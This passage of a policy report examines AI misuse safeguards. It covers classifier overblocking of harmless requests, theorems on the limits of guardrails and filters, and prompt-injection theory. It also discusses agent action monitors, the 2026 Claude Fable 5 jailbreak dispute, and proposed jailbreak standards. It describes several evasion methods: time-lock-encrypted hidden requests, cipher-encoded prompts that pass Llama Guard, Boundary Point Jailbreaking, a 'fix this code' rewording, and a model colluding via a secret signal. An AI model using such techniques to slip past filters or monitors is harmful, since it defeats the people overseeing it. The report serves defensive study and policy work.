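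### The price of strictness

A filter can block every dangerous request by blocking everything, so the share of dangerous requests it blocks means little without its refusal rate on harmless ones. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, which would be 5,000 refusals a day for a service with ten million daily requests. If ten of those requests were dangerous and the filter caught them all, 99.8 percent of the refusals would still be of harmless requests.

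The average refusal rate also doesn't show how refusals are distributed among users. If biologists sent 1 percent of the traffic and received all the refusals, 5 percent of their requests would be refused. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than in general use.

For Fable 5, Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the filters as almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's, and used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate overblocking. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer. Anthropic later changed the biology classifier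 to block far fewer harmless requests.

Developers can sometimes reduce misuse without refusing more ordinary requests. Anthropic's final classifiers had a lower rate of high-risk jailbreaks than the previous generation, refused fewer ordinary requests, and added only about 3.5 percent as much computation as the earlier classifiers had. Developers can also give some users more access than others. OpenAI gives verified security professionals cyber help that it withholds from the public, and restricts or bans accounts that show signs of malicious use. But checking identities excludes some legitimate users, and a criminal may steal a verified account.

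### Which misuse can tolerate a leaky safeguard?

An imperfect safeguard can be good enough when each successful misuse does limited harm. Suppose it stops 99 percent of attempts. If scammers make 100,000 attempts and each success costs a victim $100, the losses fall from $10 million to $100,000. Now suppose ten groups each try once to get the help they need for a weapon that could kill a million people. The same safeguard leaves about a 10 percent chance that at least one group gets that help, and repeated attempts would raise that chance.

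Small harms can still add up if attackers share a jailbreak. Seven hours of expert work is too much for one $100 scam, but spread over 1,000 scams it adds only 25 seconds to each. A developer guarding against fraud or spam therefore needs to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, but can accept that new ones will appear. Quick fixes do much less against biological weapons, because an attacker who collects all the necessary answers in one day keeps them after the fix. A developer therefore can't tolerate a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, though it may be able to tolerate one leaked answer.

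Cyber misuse ranges from a clumsy phishing email to an attack on a power grid. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that considers how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been dangerous in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today it would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

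The availability of other models matters for the same reason. Breaking into a well-defended system may take seven hours, but attackers can avoid that work if an equally capable model has downloadable weights. AISI notes that people can cheaply remove such a model's refusals and switch off its filters, and that the cost of building a model with a given capability has fallen quickly. Strong safeguards on the leading systems can still delay cheap, widespread access to dangerous help. Software companies can use a few months' delay to find and fix many of the flaws in their products, but preparing for a new biological threat could take much longer.

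## Are worst-case guarantees for open-ended models attainable?

Developers can get worst-case guarantees about particular actions of an AI system, such as never fetching a web address after reading a stranger's email. Nobody has a guarantee that covers everything an open-ended model might write, and several recent theorems seem to rule one out. But each theorem depends on assumptions that real systems may not meet. Even if a theorem proves that some input makes a system fail, an attacker may not have the resources to find it.

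### Incompleteness and undecidable policies

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed, consistent set of rules can prove every true statement about whole numbers. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies this idea to guardrails, the rules and filters that determine which prompts an AI system accepts. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, presented the result as proof that there will always be some prompt that gets an AI system to disregard its rules.

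The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which is about how far a text can be compressed. Suppose that, however large $n$ is, a checker could prove the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits" for some forbidden prompt $x$. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and output the prompt that the proof was about. Writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, so if $n$ is large enough, this program is much shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts the statement that the checker proved. For large $n$, the checker can therefore never prove such a statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

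The checker can't always prove how compressible a prompt is, but it may still be able to tell whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". A simple text search enforces this policy perfectly, yet Vassilev's argument applies to those forbidden prompts too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some prompts will evade any policy. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has the same gap, and in one of its two cases, the statement that the checker can't prove is false.

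Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive. People can express the same intent through metaphor, role-play or a gradual build-up over many messages, and a finite list of rules is unlikely to anticipate every variation. AISI had jailbroken every system it had tested by late 2025, which supports this argument but shows only that existing safeguards are vulnerable, not that there is a mathematical limit.

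Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine whether the policy forbids any given text.

An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves half of the claim. For the other half, suppose an exact guard exists. To find out whether the policy forbids a certain text, one can run the model on every possible prompt, with every possible series of random choices, until it produces the text, and then check whether the guard blocks it. This procedure is an algorithm for deciding the policy, so an exact guard cannot exist if the policy is undecidable.

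Some policies that sound simple are undecidable. Suppose a policy forbids any program that would ever delete a file. Given any other program, someone could write a new one that simulates it without touching any files, and then deletes a file if the simulation finishes. The policy forbids the new program exactly when the old one eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The wording of a policy can therefore decide whether exact enforcement is possible:

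| Policy | Is exact enforcement possible? |
|---|---|
| No text with a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| No program that deletes a file within its first million steps | Yes, by running it that long in isolation |
| No program that would ever delete a file | No, if the guard has to judge the program in advance |
| No false statement of arithmetic | No |
| No running program may delete a file | Yes, if a monitor can observe and stop every action |

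When a policy is undecidable, every guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, though these can be a negligible share of ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones at or below that rate. The guard passes only the permitted texts on a long but finite list. But no single method can construct such a guard for every list.

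Real models have a maximum output length, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Only finitely many texts fit within the limit, and a table marking each one as forbidden or permitted would be an exact guard. But a model with 100,000 possible tokens can write $10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could build the table. The length limit makes an exact guard logically possible, but leaves open whether anyone could build one in practice.

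Few of the policies companies write are undecidable in this strict sense. "Don't help anyone build a weapon" is vague, so two reviewers may disagree about whether an answer breaks it. A theorem about algorithms can't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what the policy means.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Even when an exact filter exists, it may take too much computation to run. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some models, certain harmful prompts cannot be distinguished from harmless ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model.

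The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The solver starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by $n$. If $n$ is the product of two primes $p$ and $q$, anyone who knows them can take a shortcut:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n = r^{e} \bmod n, \qquad e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1).$$

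For example, let $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Most people have to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. Someone who knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ can compute $e = 1024 \bmod 60 = 4$ and get $2^4 = 16$ at once. Real puzzles use much larger primes and far more squarings.

An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The attacker then has a language model write an innocent-looking prompt, with the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random numbers that normally determine the prompt's wording. A target model built for the purpose can recover both from the prompt, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

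This result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the filter has far less computing power than the model. Commercial filters usually do, because large ones are slow and expensive. The result also assumes that the model looks for hidden puzzles, which is more doubtful. Ball and colleagues concede that this may seem contrived, but answer that an outside filter should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. Their argument rules out a guarantee that covers all possible models, though a guarantee for a particular model could still be possible.

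They also tried a cruder disguise, a simple letter-shifting cipher, on real filters. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34 percent in plain text and 88 percent once encoded. This shows that models can sometimes decode what their filters can't. But a filter could block encoded prompts by rejecting any unreadable text. That wouldn't stop the prompts in the theorem, which look innocent.

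Filters that check the model's output have a similar limit when harm is hard to recognise. For example, a business plan might cut costs by subtly excluding certain customers, and the harm might become clear only when a company carries out the plan. Even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail in such cases. The theorem doesn't apply where harm is easy to recognise.

The first version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), also considers a model that cooperates with an attacker. If the two share a secret key and the basic assumption behind modern encryption holds, no practical filter can detect their messages, no matter how much more powerful it is than the model. This matters most for misalignment, because a deceptive model might respond to a secret signal. The input-filter theorems cover only filters without access to the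 model's internals, so they don't rule out the methods that alignment researchers are trying to develop for inspecting those internals.

### Rewriting dangerous prompts

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt before the model receives it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such defence can simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every prompt safe.

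Suppose each prompt has a harm score between 0 and 1, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The defence leaves prompts that score 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. If the defence is continuous, it must also leave unchanged the prompt they approach, which scores exactly 0.5 and is therefore not safe. The argument requires that prompts can vary gradually from safe to unsafe, without gaps.

The prompt that gets through is only borderline, so it may do no harm. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that harm rises faster near the boundary than the defence can reduce it. In earlier tests of GPT-5 Mini, no prompt scored above 0.5, so there was no unsafe region and the theorem didn't apply.

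Continuity is the assumption that real safeguards most often break. A filter that passes a prompt scored 0.499 and refuses one scored 0.5 isn't continuous, and most filters work this way. Text also changes in whole tokens rather than infinitely small steps. Bhatt and colleagues prove a second version of the result for finite sets of prompts. It shows that a defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a drawback, because a filter already does this when it replaces a thousand dangerous requests with the same harmless message.

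A computer has checked all of these proofs in the proof language Lean. That makes the theorems certain, but it doesn't show that their assumptions describe real defences.

### Instructions mixed with data

Prompt injection works when a model fails to keep its user's instructions separate from the other text it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database can never run the data as a command.

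A language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides "approve this CV" in a CV, the model receives those words in the same form as the recruiter's instructions. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. This is an engineering argument, not a proof. It shows why nobody should rely on the model to separate instructions from data, but the model may still get any particular case right.

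Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn a similar idea into a theorem. Their standard is that a model's important decisions, such as whether to refuse or use a tool, should depend on what untrusted text means and not on how someone encodes it. A model converts a word into the same numbers whether it comes from the user or from an untrusted source. They assume that this overlap persists deeper inside the model, so the model can't always tell where the word came from. Untrusted text also has to influence the model's decisions, or the model couldn't use it. Training can cover only finitely many of the endless ways to write the same thing, so they conclude that no mechanism inside the model can guarantee the standard.

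The argument shows that good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on other inputs, which is weaker than showing that a failure exists. A pupil who has correctly added a thousand pairs of numbers may have learned to add any pair, including those they never practised. Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two small models, and both models refused all of them, although the injected text changed the wording of some replies.

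The theorem doesn't cover models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that mark the source of each token with a tag nobody can forge. It also excludes systems in which outside software decides which tools the model may use.

Separating instructions from data wouldn't stop every attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The approval is a claim that may be true, not a disguised command. Ignoring such claims would block genuine refunds, and accepting them would let fraudulent ones through.

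Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that every fixed policy faces this choice. They are right if the agent has only the email to go on. But the agent could also ask the department head or look for the approval in the company's records, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't show that such checks are always unavailable.

### Can an attacker find the failing input?

If someone encrypts a file with a 128-bit key, some string of 128 binary digits will open it. Trying every string at a rate of a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years, so the file is safe in practice. Likewise, a proof that a failing input exists matters to security only if someone can find that input with a practical amount of time and computing power.

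Most of these proofs don't show that. NIST acknowledges that Vassilev's proof gives no method for constructing an attack, and neither does the theorem about undecidable policies. The time-lock construction takes an attacker little effort, but works only against a model built to respond to it. Bhatt and colleagues do give a general bound. If every step raises the harm score by at least $\delta$, an attacker needs at most $1/\delta$ steps, which is 100 steps when $\delta$ is 0.01. But this assumes steady progress, which fails when, for example, an attacker has to guess an encryption key and wrong guesses don't help find the right one.

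Experiments suggest that attackers can improve their attacks on language models step by step, much as someone can open a combination lock that clicks when a digit is right. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant against a fixed set of attacks, and fewer than 1 percent succeeded. When they used an automated attacker that kept adjusting the false context in its attacks, 96.7 percent succeeded. Experts still find jailbreaks for leading systems within hours or days.

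The argument that attackers can find failures therefore depends on measurements of current systems, and those can change, as the rise in AISI's jailbreak times for biology showed. None of the theorems limits how much effort an attack could require. But they do give a good reason to distrust any promise of perfect filtering of open-ended text that doesn't state which inputs, attackers and policies it covers.

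### Limits on what an agent can do

Developers can get firmer guarantees by limiting an agent's actions, whatever its model writes. A monitor can stop a program at the moment it tries to delete a file, even though nobody can always predict from the program's text whether it ever will. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor enforces a ban on named actions exactly, provided that it can observe and stop every action.

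*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee for agents that follow a plan made before they read anything untrusted. In one example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email while her account number is in its memory. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number, which would reveal it to the attacker. A monitor prevents the leak by withdrawing the fetch tool when the agent opens the email. The model may still try to fetch the address, but the attempt fails.

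A ban on every disclosure would be too strict, because a calendar assistant, for example, has to tell people when its user is free. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can't use it to learn anything private that the reference agent wouldn't reveal. Every plan meets this standard if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws all the tools an injection could use.

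The theorem assumes that each injection makes only one tool call, and that the model doesn't use a secret to decide when to obey. It also assumes that the attacker can't time the agent's messages. Timing can reveal information even when a person approves the exact text of a message. Suppose Alice has approved a reply, and an injection tries to send her private data instead. The monitor allows this only if the data matches the approved text. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the data matches.

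The guarantee can also make an agent much less useful. An agent that loses its email tool when it reads a message can't reply to that message. A monitor that refused every action would also count as secure, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its job. The theorem also excludes agents whose model chooses every action as it goes along, which are the most open-ended kind.

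A design called CaMeL keeps more of an agent's usefulness. One model writes a program from the user's request, and another, with no access to tools, processes the untrusted data. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. The protection can fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which one agent passes hostile text from a database to another, which then treats it as part of its user's request.

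Limits on a model's actions protect well against accidents, prompt injection and misaligned agents, but only if the limits work as intended, which they did not when Anthropic's models reached real outside systems in exercises that should have had no internet access. Limits on actions do much less against a user who wants dangerous information, because the harm is in the answer itself. A monitor would have to judge the text before the user sees it, which brings back all the difficulties of filtering.

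### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend mathematical proof from single tools to an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a three-part framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some bound. The British research funder ARIA set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme based on similar ideas.

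The proof is only as reliable as the world model and the specification. Suppose a verifier proves that an agent will never overload a power grid, but the world model leaves out a worn transmission line. That line can still fail even though the proof is correct. The verifier becomes the easier part as AI systems get better at writing formal proofs, but a better verifier can't detect that the line is missing from the model.

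Existing proofs cover much narrower systems. Dongol's theory takes about 31,600 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle and yields verdicts on 25 simple agents. Its formal description of the agent and its attacker, its definition of security, and its proof correspond to the three parts of the framework. The result applies only if the real software meets seven assumptions, including that a trusted program carries out the plan. Engineers have also verified the core of an operating system. These successes suggest that proofs can secure the software around a model well before anyone can prove that the model's advice is safe.

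### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also try to make a model incapable of giving dangerous help by removing the relevant material from its training data. If the model lacks a piece of knowledge and can't work it out or look it up, no jailbreak can extract it. In principle, this could provide a worst-case guarantee without a perfect filter.

In practice, attempts to remove a dangerous capability can leave most of it in place. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent.

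Hacking skills may be especially hard to remove because they overlap so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a bug already has much of what it needs to exploit one. Removal should work better for isolated facts that a model can't deduce, such as an unpublished detail of a weapon's design. Even then, an agent with web access might find the missing fact, and anyone who can download the model's weights might train it back in.

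## What weaker standards could policymakers accept?

Instead of a safeguard that nobody can bypass, policymakers could require evidence that skilled testers found no universal jailbreak, that attacks require more than some minimum of resources, or that a successful attack would do little damage. The US government had not settled on any such standard in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over one reported jailbreak.

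### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past the model's cyber safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to the US Treasury secretary on 11 June. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the official reason for the ban was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models.

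The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a security threat. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It warned that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

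It isn't certain what the government wanted. Herrera and Nolan, citing press accounts, report that officials insisted on guardrails that can't be bypassed. They also report that many experts consider this impossible because every current model can be jailbroken in some way. Sacks described a much smaller demand, a fix for one known problem. Anthropic could meet the smaller demand but not the larger one. No developer has shown that the larger demand can be met, though the theorems about guardrails don't prove that it's impossible for every system.

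Accounts also differ on who found the jailbreak. Anthropic and most reporters name only Amazon, but CNAS says that researchers at "Amazon and several other companies" had jailbroken the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials, but those companies may not have found jailbreaks themselves. A passage from *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the document about the jailbreak as the White House's report. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but Nolan notes that nobody has explained the basis for this suspicion.

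The sharpest disagreement is over how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and once worked on security at Microsoft. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that, by her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 software with known flaws. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its patches into test scripts by hand. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws.

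Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Officials said the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic later disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said that every other model it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic chose.

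Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the jailbreak without weakening the model for defenders. She was about half right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the commerce secretary's letter, report for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, and that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. DW reports that Anthropic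 also committed to look for security risks and address them. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. These terms call for testing, repair and reporting, which is a much weaker standard than guardrails that nobody can bypass.

### No known universal jailbreak

One plausible standard would require a developer to show that capable people searched hard for a universal jailbreak and found none. A government institute or an outside company can do the search if the developer gives it enough access. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 already met this standard on the day it went offline. The US government, AISI and private testers had attacked it for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

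Developers can game the standard most easily by not learning about their models' failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe how this can happen, deliberately or not. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper once emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, but participants must sign agreements that can silence them indefinitely. Companies may also avoid acknowledging reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record of the danger could later help someone prove negligence.

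Developers also grade most reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish. A company that wants to avoid reporting a failure can decide that a jailbreak wasn't broad enough to count as universal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected developer and allow publication after a limited time. The software industry has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. Then "no known universal jailbreak" would at least mean that nobody had reported one to an organisation with no stake in the result.

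Even an honest search for universal jailbreaks can miss dangerous ones that work only on a narrow topic, such as the software that controls power stations.

### Resistance to a fixed set of attacks

A regulator could instead publish a list of attacks and require models to withstand them. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that Gleave runs, proposed such a test in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Minimal Standard. It covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

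The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 contain the harmful request, for example as missing text in an invented technical manual. Another 21 strengthen the attack, for example by giving the model a persona, and 17 disguise the content by encoding it or turning it into an image. The remaining six are follow-up messages. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the researchers tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that experts had assembled. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one domain.

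| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Anyone with ordinary access to a model can repeat a test like this, which makes the standard much easier to check than the others. It is also fair to developers, because the defences needed to pass are public and several companies already use them. According to Timm and colleagues, failing the test shows that a model lacks up-to-date protection, but a model may pass and still be insecure.

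The arithmetic supports their caution. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random trials is consistent with a success rate as high as 0.3 percent. If the sample was representative, up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could be universal jailbreaks. The test also excludes attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are the ones skilled people use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a perfect score, to help with cyberattacks.

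Results also depend on the list. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 either, but the security company 0DIN says that 91 jailbreaks from its own catalogue worked on that model, and 11 worked on Fable 5 before access ended. 0DIN's counts aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's because they may include narrow jailbreaks.

A developer can game a fixed list of attacks by training on it. FAR.AI is partly protected against this because it can draw new combinations, and it plans to revise the standard as attacks change. A regulator would have to do the same, keep some attacks secret, and count refusals of harmless requests.

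### A minimum work factor

The figures in the table suggest a different rule, under which a model passes if finding a jailbreak takes at least a certain amount of money or expert time. This rule is closer to what policymakers want to know because it measures the effort an attack takes, rather than resistance to a particular list of tricks. AISI's testing times already provide a rough version of this measure.

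The measured work factor depends on who attacks. Random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in 6.3 percent of tries, while expert combinations succeeded in 77 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8 and 46 percent. A developer that hires mediocre testers can therefore report a high work factor. An independent tester would have to choose the attackers, and the rule would have to specify their skills, tools and access.

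A new attack technique can also invalidate earlier measurements, and a regulator would then have to measure every model again. Closed models used to be hard to attack because attackers couldn't tell from a refusal how close an attempt had come to working. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, from February 2026, gets around this. CNAS explains that the attacker adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, and uses the share that get through as a score. The attacker then changes the wording to raise the score, and gradually removes the distortions until the undistorted prompts work too.

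### Grading the severity of each jailbreak

The standards so far treat a jailbreak as a fault in the model. A severity scale accepts that jailbreaks will turn up, and ties the response to how much harm each one could do. CNAS proposes four axes:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in a domain, or several domains.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation, or extended work by an agent.
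- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting help is, compared with what people can already get.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

CNAS wants the National Security Agency and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models and grade it. The response could then range from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access.

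The draft scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others has similar axes, but with ease of attack instead of depth. The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools provide, scoring stops and the level is 0. Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported the draft in August and called on other developers to join the work.

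The phrase "Fix this code" shows how much depends on that first axis. It would score near the top for discoverability because it has been widely reported and takes no skill to use. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models can find the same flaws, it gets a 0. Anthropic helped write the scale, and its own incident hardly counts on it. That is a reason to have someone else do the grading, but not to reject the scale, since help that is already available would also score low on CNAS's axes.

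Grading a jailbreak's severity by comparing it with existing tools has a less obvious weakness. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, attackers can get the same help there, so jailbreaks of every other company's models receive lower grades even though the overall danger has grown. Graders could correct for this by also tracking how much help attackers can get from all public models together.

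### Testing and repairing until attacks don't pay

According to NIST, Vassilev concludes from his theorem about guardrails that developers should keep red teams searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against the attacks they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

For a criminal who wants money, the condition is easy to write down. Suppose a jailbreak costs $C$ to find, each use earns $v$, the criminal uses it $r$ times a day, and the developer blocks it after $T$ days. The attack loses money if

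$$C > v\,r\,T.$$

If finding the jailbreak costs $10,000 and 50 uses a day earn $100 each, the criminal breaks even after two days. If the developer fixes it within one day, the criminal loses $5,000. Halving the repair time does as much to make the attack unprofitable as doubling the cost of finding the jailbreak, and may be much easier. The formula doesn't work for a spy agency or a terrorist, who may not care about profit, or for an attacker who needs to use the jailbreak only once.

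Under this standard, a developer would have to document how quickly it finds and fixes jailbreaks. Since the Fable dispute, Anthropic has opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks and said it would create a team to monitor its main channels around the clock. An auditor could report test jailbreaks without warning and time the response.

The obvious way for a company to cheat is to fix a jailbreak only superficially. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because companies patch them, but they expect the underlying method to still work when reworded. An auditor should therefore try several variations after each repair. The claim that Anthropic's new classifier blocks over 99 percent of cases is about the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new technique.

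### Limiting the damage, or not using the model

The NCSC's advice assumes that an attack will eventually succeed. David C suggests that designers ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model controls, then remove whatever makes the answer unacceptable. A simple rule is that a model reading text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an assistant that opens a stranger's email can't do anything the stranger couldn't. Logs of failed tool calls can also reveal an attacker who is still refining a prompt injection.

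David C concludes that if the residual risk is still intolerable, the task may not suit a language model. None of the other standards so far includes the option of not using a model. A hospital might let a model summarise patients' letters but not change their prescriptions, however well the model did in tests.

An auditor can check this standard by reading the list of tools and permissions, without having to find a jailbreak. An organisation can get around it by adding tools after passing the audit, or by splitting a forbidden action among several agents. Like any limit on actions, this standard does little to stop a user who wants dangerous information.

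### Defences outside the model, or no release

Some researchers think policymakers worry too much about the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, because it often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. For example, a polite email asking someone to click a link may be marketing or fraud, depending on where the link goes, which a spam filter or browser can check. With Bommasani, they wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks.

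For cyberattacks, resilience means fixing flaws, limiting what each account can do and keeping backups. Those measures work against every attacker, including one who uses a Chinese model with no safeguards. During the Fable dispute, about 100 security professionals made a similar case in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief. In a passage quoted by Kahn, they warned that it is dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders. Stamos told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

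Resilience is hard to use as a standard for releasing a model, though, because nobody can certify that society is ready. A developer could also release a dangerous model and leave hospitals and water companies to deal with the consequences.

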